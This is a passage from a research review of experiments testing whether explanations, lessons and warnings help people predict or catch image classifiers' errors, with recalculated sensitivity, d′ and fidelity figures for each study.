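People accepted explanations easily in Kim and colleagues' agreement task. Participants saw one prediction at a time, without its class name, and judged from the explanation whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for ProtoPNet's prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* separated the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which is not how many such models work. The result may therefore underestimate what people could learn from the full display.

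Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, drew boxes around five pairs of matching patches in the picture and each neighbor. They tested 709 people, about 60 for each type of explanation on each set of pictures, with half the labels wrong. On ImageNet, people with no explanation did best, at 81.6%, but each group saw a different set of pictures and a different classifier's labels. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet.

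On birds, the boxes did help. People using one version, CHM-Corr, scored 69.7%, compared with 65.7% when the researchers hid the boxes and showed only the neighbors. The researchers emphasize that people with boxes also rejected more wrong labels than those with no explanation or with ordinary neighbors. But they rejected more correct labels too:

| Explanation on birds | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | d′ | Accuracy if 15% of labels are wrong |
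|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 10.1% | 1.05 | 82.6% |
| Ordinary neighbors | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 | 86.8% |
| Neighbors with matched patches | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 | 81.1% |

The last two columns, which follow from the rejection rates, suggest that people with ordinary neighbors were at least as good at telling right labels from wrong ones as people with matched patches, but needed more doubt before they rejected a label. This lowered their score when half the labels were wrong. On a classifier that errs 15% of the time, which is close to the real error rate, they would do best and would be the only group to beat someone who accepts every label. The comparison is rough because the groups saw different pictures, and people might reject fewer labels if they knew that errors were rare.

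### Where explanations helped

The results differ partly because the experimenters asked people to do different things and compared them with different baselines.

| Explanation | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five saliency maps at once (Shen and Huang) | Predict the wrong label, knowing there was an error | Photograph and true label | Worse: 63% against 73% |
| Grad-CAM during training (Colin and colleagues) | Predict the output for new huskies and wolves | Training without maps | Better: 84% against 63% |
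| Six types of saliency map during training (Colin and colleagues) | Predict the output for new foxes | Training without maps | No significant difference |
| Neighbors of any class (Glasgow and colleagues) | Predict whether the classifier will be right | Feedback alone | Better: 14.3 against 12.8 out of 20 |
| Grad-CAM for four unnamed classes (Kim and colleagues) | Identify the model's wrong choice on birds | Guessing | Better: 54% against 25% |
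| Three neighbors from the predicted class (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen) | Check a label | Label and confidence | 76% against 72% on ImageNet; worse on dogs |
| Matched patches (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen) | Check a bird label | The same neighbors without boxes | Better: 70% against 66% |

The best evidence that explanations help people predict a model's outputs comes from the husky and wolf experiment. People trained with maps predicted the outputs for new pictures without any help, and did much better than a group trained without maps. But that model had one regular fault, which people could see once a map showed it. The errors on foxes are more like those that remain in an ordinary classifier, and none of the maps helped people predict them.

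## From 2021: people expect the machine to see what they see

In a 2021 experiment, Yang and colleagues asked people to predict which label an image classifier would give. Without any explanation, participants picked the classifier's label 85% of the time when that label was correct, but only 33% when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to belief projection, in which people predict that the classifier will give the label they would give themselves. Someone who sees a barn in a photograph, for example, has little reason to expect the label "flagpole".

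Explanations helped people anticipate more errors, but whether they raised people's scores depends on how many errors the test contains. It is also not obvious that people are wrong to expect the classifier to see what they see.

### What people predicted

The experiment divided 631 Mechanical Turk participants among 15 conditions and gave them no feedback. The classifier had mislabeled two thirds of the pictures. For the pictures it had labeled correctly, the two labels offered were the correct one and a class the classifier easily confused with it. The classifier was a ResNet-50 with a different final layer, and a version trained on all of ImageNet's classes was right only 53% of the time.

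The study mainly compared 76 people who saw only the photograph and the two labels with 66 who also saw saliency maps and example pictures.

| | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect belief projection | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| People without explanations | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| People with examples and maps | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |

People without explanations had about the same overall fidelity as random guessing would give, but they were clearly not guessing. Their answers were closest to perfect projection, except that they chose the classifier's wrong label on about a third of its errors.

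Some of those choices probably involved no foresight. A person who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart will sometimes pick the wrong label by accident. Participants picked the wrong label on about 15% of the pictures that the classifier got right, so they probably did so by accident at least as often on the pictures it got wrong. The remaining 18 percentage points may reflect suspicion of the classifier. But pictures that classifiers get wrong tend to be somewhat harder for people too, which would cause more accidents.

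Wrong labels in ImageNet may also have contributed. When an image is mislabeled, a person who simply names what they see can match the classifier's output and get credit for predicting an error.

Yang and colleagues used each picture's recorded label as a stand-in for what participants thought it showed, since people are generally good at labeling ImageNet pictures. They did not ask participants for their own labels, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people's predictions matched their own answers.

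### Familiar and unfamiliar classes

If people expect the classifier to see what they see, they should be most confident that it will be right when they find the choice easy themselves. As a test, seven raters said whether they could match the labels in each pair to the right pictures. A pair's familiarity score was the share of raters who said they could.

On familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct outputs but worse at predicting its errors. Based on the regression coefficients, the odds of predicting a correct output were roughly three times as high for a pair that all seven raters found familiar as for one that none did, while the odds of predicting a wrong output were about 60% lower.

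This fits belief projection, but it also fits the simpler idea that people expect classifiers to be accurate. Someone with that expectation would think the classifier can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier, but if they couldn't do so themselves, they would have to guess which label it gave. For a barn, they would pick "barn" every time. Their scores would vary with familiarity just as they would under belief projection, even if they had no idea whether the classifier sees pictures as they do.

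### How Bayesian teaching picks examples

The explanations came from Bayesian teaching, a method that selects training pictures likely to lead a learner to the classifier's answer. For the barn photograph, participants saw two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles.

To choose the four pictures, a program simulates a learner that has only those examples to go on. It then calculates the probability that this learner would give the photograph the classifier's label, "flagpole":

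score = fit with flagpole pair ÷ (fit with flagpole pair + fit with barn pair)

Here "fit" means how probable the photograph would be as another member of the class that the pair came from. If it fits the flagpoles four times as well as the barns, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. In the full formula, the probability of choosing a set of examples is proportional to its score:

probability of choosing a set = its score ÷ sum of the scores of all possible sets

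There are about 100 billion possible sets of examples for each photograph, so the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs from each class and combined them into a million sets. They called a set "helpful" if it scored above 0.8. Some participants instead saw "random" sets with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some sets pointed toward the wrong answer.

The saliency maps use the same idea with pixels instead of whole pictures. The program hides parts of the photograph with 1,000 random masks and calculates the probability of the classifier's label for each masked version. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a higher probability, so the areas those masks left visible stand out on the map.

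Maps and examples helped in different ways. Maps improved people's predictions when the classifier was wrong, but made them worse when it was right. They also made people more willing to expect errors on things they recognized easily. For instance, the map of the barn showed that the classifier gave more weight to the barn's weathervane than to the building.

Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar classes, perhaps because they taught people what those classes look like. They made no significant difference when the classifier was wrong. The simulated learner seems to be a poor model of people when the classifier is wrong. It shares the classifier's architecture and learned features, and its scores did not predict how well people anticipated errors.

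The program also needs the classifier's output to choose helpful examples, so participants saw pictures selected to lead them to the answer they were supposed to predict. This makes the modest improvement more surprising.

### When errors are rare

People with explanations scored higher on a test with twice as many errors as correct outputs. Their scores for any other error rate e follow from sensitivity and specificity:

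fidelity = (1 − e) × sensitivity + e × specificity

If the classifier were wrong on 5% of pictures, fidelity would be

- 0.95 × 85.26% + 0.05 × 32.54% = 82.6% without explanations
- 0.95 × 78.90% + 0.05 × 43.98% = 77.2% with explanations.

The ranking reverses. On a set of 1,000 pictures, the same rates would give these results:

| | Errors predicted, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of predicted errors that are real | Fidelity |
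|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 16 | 140 | 10% | 82.6% |
| With examples and maps | 22 | 200 | 10% | 77.2% |
| Perfect belief projection | 0 | 0 | None predicted | 95% |

These figures are calculated from the averages that Yang and colleagues report, and they assume that both rates would stay the same when errors are rare. That is plausible in one respect, because participants received no feedback and had little chance to adapt to the high error rate. But the experiment used an unusual selection of classes, and on every error it offered people the classifier's wrong label as an option, which is help an overseer would not normally have.

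On the same assumption, explanations raise fidelity only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 36% of pictures. They might still be useful to an overseer at lower error rates. In the example, an overseer who checked every picture that people with explanations flagged would look at 66 more pictures and find about six more errors. Checking 66 of the unflagged pictures at random would find about three errors.

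The explanations did little to help people tell the classifier's errors from its correct outputs. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them. Most of the change was in the criterion, as people with explanations were more willing to predict an error whether or not there was one. Matched patches had a similar effect, making people reject more bird labels, both correct and incorrect. Some people may have gained more than the average, since scores varied more in the group with explanations.

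### Errors on clear photographs

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's errors on natural adversarial images, where people have little reason to expect a mistake. Its 160 participants, divided equally into four groups, saw no explanation, saliency maps, examples, or both maps and examples.

Participants again chose between two labels. The 89 photographs consisted of 30 that a ResNet-50 had labeled correctly, 29 ordinary ImageNet photographs that it had mislabeled, and 30 natural adversarial examples. The table below converts the paper's regression coefficients into fidelity for a typical participant and class. Its last column compares natural adversarial examples with correctly labeled photographs.

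| Explanation | Natural adversarial examples | Ordinary errors | Correct outputs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% | 1.3 |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% | 0.8 |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% | 1.1 |

Without explanations, people predicted the classifier's ordinary errors about as rarely as its errors on natural adversarial examples. This makes it less likely that wrong labels explain most of the errors people seemed to foresee. By Guo's estimates, wrong labels are much more common among ordinary errors, so if they had a large effect, people should have seemed to foresee ordinary errors more often.

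Saliency maps and examples each helped people catch errors, and maps helped more. Based on the coefficients Folke, Li and colleagues report for natural adversarial examples, the gain from maps was a little over twice as large (1.01 for maps, 0.46 for examples), though they describe it as about four times larger.

The two effects were not additive. People who saw both predicted 47% of the errors on natural adversarial examples, slightly fewer than people who saw only maps. If the effects had been additive, they would have predicted about 60%. One possible reason is that the full display, with five photographs and a map of each, was hard to take in.

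Every kind of explanation made people worse at predicting correct outputs. The loss was small with maps, so they may have improved people's ability to tell errors from correct outputs (d′), although the estimate is uncertain when sensitivity is so close to 100%. The loss was much larger with examples, which helped people catch some extra errors but led to so many false alarms that d′ fell.

### How a map changes someone's mind

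Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a mathematical account of what people do with a saliency map. A person starts with an expectation about the classifier's label. They then compare the map with the areas they would have marked themselves to justify each label, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

belief in a label after seeing the map ∝ belief before × probability of the map given that label

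The second term falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to what the person would have drawn. Suppose someone is 73% sure that the classifier will label the image "toaster" and 27% sure that it will label it "quill". If the map is four times as probable under "quill" as under "toaster", their belief in "toaster" drops to about 40%, so they now predict "quill".

The researchers tested this with the same 89 photographs. They asked other participants to circle the important areas for each label, to find out what people would have drawn. Forty-one people who saw no maps expected the correct label on 73% of trials, although the classifier was right on only 34% of the photographs. Among 46 people who saw maps, fidelity was about 14 percentage points higher on errors and 3 points lower on correct outputs. The maps lowered fidelity on 33 of the photographs.

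The model predicted these answers well, with a correlation of 0.86 across photographs, and did better than a version that ignored the maps. But its starting beliefs came from the predictions of the group without maps, so its success doesn't show that those predictions came from projection. The same calculation would work if people had expected the classifier to be accurate.

### A bias or a sensible default

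Whatever people's reasons, predicting the label they believe is correct makes sense if they know only that the classifier is usually right. With two labels to choose from, someone who recognizes the picture should predict the other label only if they think an error is more likely than not. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of pictures, the odds are 19 to 1 against an error, so a warning sign would justify predicting an error only if it were more than 19 times as common among pictures the classifier gets wrong as among those it gets right.

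In the 2021 experiment, the "robot" was wrong two thirds of the time, so the best default was to choose the label that looked wrong. But participants knew only that it sometimes made mistakes, and most people would not take "sometimes" to mean that often. Their low specificity is therefore weak evidence of a bias.

A sensible default can still be of little use for oversight, since it reveals the classifier's errors only where they overlap with people's own.

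Psychologists have had a similar debate about how people predict each other. Someone with no other information can reasonably treat their own opinion as a sample of one. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, argue that people give their own views more weight than this justifies. Their participants estimated how many people would agree with statements from a personality test. The bias persisted even when participants had learned about it, had received feedback on how many people actually agreed, or both.

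A similar experiment could test whether projection onto classifiers is a bias. Researchers could tell people how often a classifier is wrong, give them feedback, and vary the error rate between groups. If projection is a sensible default, people should largely abandon it when two thirds of the outputs are wrong. If they keep choosing the true label even though they get feedback and it lowers their scores, they are giving their own view too much weight.

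Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment gives some evidence against a stubborn bias. Its control group predicted too many errors rather than too few, so people could evidently expect the classifier to differ from them, even if they were wrong about which pictures it would misclassify.

It is also unclear whether people expect AI to resemble them or just to perform well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI's performance relative to their own, which suggests they expect it to perform well. But *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge what is difficult for an AI by what is difficult for humans. If people just thought AI was good at everything, human difficulty should matter much less.

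Questions without a correct answer can help separate the two expectations. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make choices about matters such as risk and generosity, and then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In one problem, people decided how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger. On average they gave 27 and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49.

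People's predictions also followed their individual choices. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more. People's generosity also predicted what they expected GPT-4o to do in a giving problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. In a second experiment, people projected their choices onto other people to a similar degree. He and colleagues found no evidence that experience with generative AI substantially reduced the effect.

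Generous and selfish people made different predictions, which a general belief that AI is competent can't easily explain unless each person thought their own choice was the competent one. But the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. People who know little about GPT-4o may reasonably use their own choice as a clue, and the experiment doesn't establish how much weight they should give it. Dividing tokens is also a very different task from recognizing a barn.

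A more direct test with photographs would be to have people label each one, tell them the true label whenever they are wrong, and then have them guess the classifier's label. They should guess the true label if they expect the classifier to be accurate, and their own first answer if they expect it to label photographs as they do.

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), seven radiology residents and a medical student each checked eight X-rays for pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung. After diagnosing each X-ray, they saw examples and saliency maps and predicted the AI's diagnosis. They predicted about six of the eight correctly on average, although the AI was wrong on half. Their own diagnoses were related to their predictions when the AI had found pneumothorax, but not when it hadn't.

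However, the maps showed the AI's probability of pneumothorax at each point in the X-ray. The AI bases its diagnosis on those probabilities, so the maps may have revealed much of the answer. Participants made no predictions before seeing the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much they would have relied on their own diagnoses without the explanations.

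## From 2022: teaching people where a model fails

Feedback on one picture shows someone that the model failed on that picture, but not where else it will fail. A lesson can cover a region, a group of similar inputs on which the model is often wrong, such as road photographs taken at night. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, worked out how to choose examples that teach people these regions. In their experiment, presented at a conference in 2022, only half of the 50 people who received lessons drew the right conclusions from them.

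That experiment used text, while later studies used photographs. In one of them, lessons about regions improved people's decisions. But these studies mostly scored the final answers people gave while they could see the model's output, so they provide less evidence about whether people could foresee the errors.

### Choosing the examples

The method assumes that a person decides, for each input, whether to answer it or let the model answer. They start with a habit, such as giving the model whatever they find difficult. A lesson changes that habit only for inputs that are similar enough to the lesson's example, within a certain radius of it.

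The program needs labelled inputs, a measure of how similar they are, and an estimate of how often people get each one wrong. It then works as follows:

1. For each input, it works out whether the person or the model is more likely to be right, which gives the best decision for that input.
2. It tries each input as an example, with different radii, and calculates how many mistakes the person would still make if they applied that example's best decision to everything inside the radius.
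3. It keeps the example and radius that remove the most mistakes, then searches for the next pair.

In the strictest version, every input inside the radius must have the same best decision. Mozannar and colleagues prove that in this case, under their assumptions about how people learn, the chosen examples remove at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many mistakes as the best possible set would.

In each lesson, the person answers the example and sees the correct answer, the model's answer and the recommended decision. They then see two contrasting examples that mark the edge of the region, along with words typical of the region. Finally, they write their own rule.

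Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. After nine lessons, the workers got 15 test questions, 7 of which the AI would get right. They could hand a question to the AI but could not see its answer first, so to use it well they needed some idea of when it would be right.

Twenty-five of the 50 people wrote rules that named the right topics. Many of the others wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, such as saying the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. In a comparison group, whose lessons did not describe the regions, 14 of 50 found the right rules. People with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on their final answers, compared with 53.5 for people with inaccurate rules, but those with accurate rules may have been more careful readers.

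Even people with accurate rules were not much better at choosing which questions to hand over. The AI scored 46.7 on the full test and 53.4 on the questions they gave it, so they chose only a little better than chance. Their rules were on the screen throughout, so forgetting them cannot be the reason. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often didn't follow their own rules. Some may also have kept a question because they knew the answer, even if they expected the AI to get it right too.

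The paper's only image test used simulated people, who recognized six of ten classes perfectly, guessed on the rest and learned every lesson as intended. Four chosen examples raised their accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random ones raised it to 95.3%. A few lessons can therefore be enough for someone who learns perfectly, but the text experiment suggests that many real people would learn less from them.

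### Rules for blurred road photographs

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people ready-made rules instead of asking them to write their own. They had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. An object detector gave its answer with a confidence score and drew a box around any light it found.

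To find the regions, the researchers first had 25 people judge photographs with and without the AI. They trained programs on 400 examples to estimate how well people would do on the rest of the collection. They then used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same numerical space, so that photographs close together would tend to fit the same description.

Each region has a center, a radius and a set of weights for the numbers that represent a photograph and the AI's output. The program looks for the region where people would avoid the most mistakes by changing their usual decision, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The region can't be too small or too large, and one decision should be best for most of it. The program then looks for another region where changing the decision would avoid some of the remaining mistakes. The study used ten regions.

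A language model described each region in words. It received captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and 5 from outside, and summarized what distinguished them. The program then found a photograph outside the region that fit the summary well and one inside that fit it badly, and prompted the model for a better summary. In one example, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night, but the first summary didn't say the highways were empty because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program found a busy street as a counterexample, the model's new summary specified an uncongested highway.

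Participants began with a card that listed the AI's accuracy overall (78%) and on several kinds of photograph. The AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights but on only 62% of those with one to four. These figures are hard to use, because a person who can't tell whether a photograph contains a traffic light doesn't know which figure applies.

For each region, people then judged one photograph with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next they saw a description of the region, the recommended decision, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a gallery of examples. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Each condition had 50 people, and each test had 20 photographs.

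| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Practice and feedback on regions from another method, no descriptions | 80.4% |
| Full lessons | 82.6% |
| Full lessons and a recommendation during the test | 79.9% |
| Recommendation during the test only | 81.4% |

People who took the full lessons got about one more photograph in 20 right than people who used the AI without lessons. This was the only significant improvement over that group (p = 0.042). Those who took the full lessons also used a special button to accept the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of photographs compared with 16.5%.

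The written rules probably didn't produce the gain. Several descriptions would fit almost any road photograph, such as "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". The most specific one described mostly highways at night in clear weather, and none was as explicit as "the model misses traffic lights at night". People who practiced without descriptions scored only 2.2 points lower than those with full lessons, a difference within the margin of error. The practice may also have made people better at reading blurred photographs. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they didn't test the taught group without the AI.

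The regions themselves may have been poor. When Mozannar and colleagues created artificial regions of good and bad performance in the road photographs, their method barely recovered them, scoring 0.02 for agreement with the true regions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate experiment with text questions, the lessons made no difference to accuracy.

### Warnings beside the picture

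Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested what happens when people know where an AI is weak. They recruited 225 people from Mechanical Turk for three tasks. The two image tasks were sorting satellite images into ten classes and identifying ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked without an AI, 25 saw the AI's labels, and 25 saw the labels with warnings about the AI's weak spots.

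The researchers made up the AI's labels so that they could control its errors:

| Images shown to each person | Satellite task | Bird task | Wrong AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All ten classes | All ten species | 1 |
| 5 | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens | 3 |
| 5 | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | 4 |

Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 images. The warnings appeared beside the ten images from the two weak groups and said, for example, that the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time.

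On the satellite images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People were already right about 90% of the time without help, and those who saw only the AI's labels could spot its mistakes for themselves.

On the birds, people with warnings scored about 8 percentage points higher than people without an AI (95% interval 0 to 16, p = 0.048). They did not score significantly higher than people who saw the AI's labels without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly on woodpeckers, where labels alone lowered accuracy compared with having no AI, and people with warnings scored significantly higher than people with labels alone.

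People may have benefited from the warnings without looking closely at the woodpeckers. If the AI's wrong label was always the other species in the pair, someone who swapped every label would get four out of five right. For the wrens, swapping every label would get only three out of five right, and the warnings made no significant difference.

The assembly-line and baseball experiments left open whether people fail to learn a model's errors because they can't find the rule or because they can't use it. The woodpecker result suggests that people can use a rule when it is specific and indicates what to do. But the warnings appeared automatically, so nobody had to remember a rule or recognize when it applied to a picture. People also saw the AI's label and could check it, so Cabrera and colleagues did not measure whether people could predict errors.

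### How far a good rule goes

Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 road photographs. Night scenes account for 100 of the photographs and 20 of the errors, so the rule "expect errors at night" covers 10% of the photographs and 40% of the errors. The model is wrong on 20% of the night photographs and 3.3% of the daytime ones.

| Strategy | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy of predictions |
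|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an error | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Predict an error on every night photograph | 20 | 30 | 80 | 89% |
| The same, with some photographs misjudged | 19 | 31 | 151 | 82% |

Someone who follows the rule perfectly has a real ability to anticipate errors, with a d′ of about 1.1, but their predictions are less accurate than if they had never expected an error. The rule is much more useful for deciding what to check. Checking the 100 night photographs finds 20 errors, compared with about 5 in 100 photographs chosen at random.

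In any such case, the error rate inside the region is four times the overall rate, so the model is wrong on most photographs there only if it is wrong on more than 12.5% of all photographs. If the model is more accurate than that, a person who wants to predict each output correctly should still expect it to be right at night.

The last row of the table shows someone who recognizes 80 of the night photographs but mistakes 90 daytime ones, perhaps of tunnels or dark streets, for night scenes. They catch almost as many errors but raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

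*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that people have trouble matching cases to descriptions. It tested lessons about a language model's failures on text questions and scored people on how well they predicted the model's errors, rather than on their final answers. After the lessons, people predicted failures better in ten subjects and worse in four. The descriptions specifically mentioned nine of the ten, so people seem to have improved mainly where they could easily tell that a description applied.

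A rule also depends on the labels used to find it. Many of the errors counted on ImageNet come from wrong labels, so an apparent region of failure may just be a group of mislabelled photographs.

### Whether people keep and transfer the rules

The experiments on road photographs and birds tested people in the same session as the lessons or warnings. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people taught rules about an image model still remember them days or weeks later.

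The 2021 text experiment contained a small test of transfer, because the lessons left out 2 of the 11 topics. On the questions that taught participants handed to the AI, it scored 51 for topics in the lessons and 43 for the others. In the group without lessons, the AI's scores on the two sets of topics were almost the same. This would fit with people learning only about the topics they had studied, but there were too few questions on the other topics to be confident.

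Older research on learning suggests that people may have limited success applying what they are taught to new cases. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites findings that people seldom notice without prompting that a rule they know applies to a new case, although they have applied a statistical rule from one domain in another. It also cites evidence that people check an aid's advice more after experiencing its failures than after only being told about them. If this holds for image models, lessons should let people make mistakes as well as list the model's weak spots.

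### After the model changes

Updating a model can make a rule about its errors wrong, even if people remember the rule perfectly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with the assembly-line game, in which workers learned from feedback when Marvin made errors. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors; for example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For others, it introduced new errors.

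Workers did better after an update that only removed errors. When the update introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn the error boundary again. The payoffs help explain the difference, because trusting Marvin where it has begun to fail costs a worker much more than needlessly distrusting it.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a score for how well an update preserves what people have learned:

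compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version got right

They found ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. One model that predicted deaths in hospital improved with more training data, but its compatibility was only 0.40. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

The score doesn't show whether a particular rule still works. Suppose developers retrain the road model on more night photographs, and it now gets 40 of the 1,000 wrong, only 4 of them at night. Checking the 100 night photographs would find 4 errors, no more than checking 100 at random would find on average. Yet even if all 40 errors were new, the model would still get right 910 of the 950 photographs it got right before, so compatibility would be 96%. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 when all the errors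 are new, but their own formula doesn't give 0 for an accurate model.

More recent papers describe the same problem but don't test rules about images. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that updates cause the most trouble for people who already know a system well and feel confident in it, and that these people adapt more slowly if they can't tell what changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. In an experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people chose much worse moves after the researchers lowered the AI's quality, then partly recovered.

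Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving people new descriptions whenever the model changes. They did not test this, and developers would need to measure each new version on labelled pictures to find out which old descriptions still applied.

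## From 2022: picking out the photographs that models get wrong

People may not need lessons to recognize some of the photographs that a classifier will get wrong. In *Trivial or Impossible*, presented at a conference in 2022, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of photographs, one that every network in the comparison had labeled correctly and one that every network had labeled incorrectly. People picked the one that was easier for a network 81.4% of the time.

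That score is far better than the 54% that untrained people managed with the visual question answering model in 2017. But the photographs were all either very easy or very hard, and an overseer mostly sees pictures in between.

### Photographs that every network gets right or wrong

Meding and colleagues wanted to know why different networks make such similar errors. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, a small standard network, changing one thing at a time, such as the order of the training pictures or the random numbers the network started from. A few variants differed more, and they trained some on only half the training data. On average, the variants labeled 69% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

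All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images, which Meding and colleagues call "trivial", and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%, which they call "impossible". If all the images were equally difficult and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of the images (0.69¹³) and all 13 would be wrong on practically none.

They then compared 11 much more varied models, including a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, a network trained on pictures with altered textures, and CLIP. This time they allowed one model to disagree with the rest. By that rule, 46.0% of the images were trivial, 11.5% were impossible, and 42.5% were in between.

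Models in other fields share errors too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* tested classifiers on close-up photographs of skin lesions and found 823 photographs that every model misclassified. If each photograph had been equally likely to cause an error, there would have been between zero and about three such photographs.

Errors are easier to anticipate when many networks share them. When many networks fail on the same picture, the cause probably lies in the picture or its label, and a person looking at it has some chance of noticing the cause. If each network failed on different pictures, nobody could predict a failure without knowing the particular network.

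### Nine observers and 149 pairs

Nine observers each judged 149 pairs at their own pace, deciding which picture would be easier for a network. Their scores ranged from 72% to 89%, and even 72% is far too high to be luck over so many pairs.

Only two of the nine participants were entirely new to research on these networks. Four more knew about the networks but not the purpose of the experiment. Meding and colleagues conclude that even people without machine learning experience can tell easy images from difficult ones. That holds for the two novices, since nobody scored below 72%, but two people are too few to show how well novices do on average.

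The observers tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average κ of 0.59 between them. If the observers were equally accurate, Klein and colleagues' formula implies that when one chose the wrong picture, another did too about two thirds of the time. Most mistakes were therefore not slips of attention. Some impossible pictures apparently look easy to nearly everyone, and asking a second person would seldom reveal them.

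Observers may have judged some of the pairs correctly from the class of object alone. About 60% of ImageNet's bird pictures are trivial and fewer than 5% are impossible. Among tools, containers and other miscellaneous objects, only about 20% are trivial and 10% are impossible. Meding and colleagues do not describe matching the two pictures in a pair by class, so an observer who always chose a bird over a spatula as the easier picture would have scored well on pairs that offered that choice. Knowing which classes are harder is useful, but it is more like knowing a region where the model is weak than being able to judge single photographs.

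Such a rule is also not obvious to everyone. The ten classes on which the basic ResNet-18 was most accurate include the Leonberg, a dog breed that many people could not name, and the earthstar, a fungus. The ten worst include ladles, spatulas and sunglasses. People who judged how hard a class was by whether they could name it themselves would often predict the opposite.

Meding and colleagues' second experiment casts doubt on their claim that wrong labels have only a minor influence on the number of impossible images. The researchers started with 100 images of each kind, removed those with known label errors, and then cut every group to the size of the smallest. That left 57 per group, so 43 images in one group, presumably the impossible one, had wrong labels.

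Suppose that 43% of the impossible images in the pairs also had wrong labels. If observers could only guess on those pairs, they would have averaged at most

0.57 × 100% + 0.43 × 50% = 78.5%,

even with a perfect score on all the others. They averaged 81.4%. So unless the pairs contained fewer label errors, observers must have picked out some of the mislabeled pictures as well. This is quite possible if labels are more often wrong on cluttered pictures, which also look difficult. But it means that part of what people foresaw was a mistake by whoever labeled the picture, not a mistake by the network.

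### What the difficult photographs look like

The second experiment was meant to find out what distinguishes the three kinds of image. Eight observers looked at the same 300 images, 100 of each kind. For each image, they said how many categories of object it contained, whether there was a main category, and whether the objects appeared in an unusual way, such as from an odd angle or at an odd size. The table gives the networks' average accuracy with known label errors removed.

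| Observers' answer | Networks' accuracy |
|---|---|
| There is a main category | 64% |
| Maybe | 44% |
| There is no main category | 37% |
| Normal presentation | 61% |
| Slightly odd | 55% |
| Very odd | 34% |

The networks also did worse as the number of categories rose. The correlation was −0.37, so that number accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in accuracy between images. Meding and colleagues acknowledge that no single factor they examined explains the difference.

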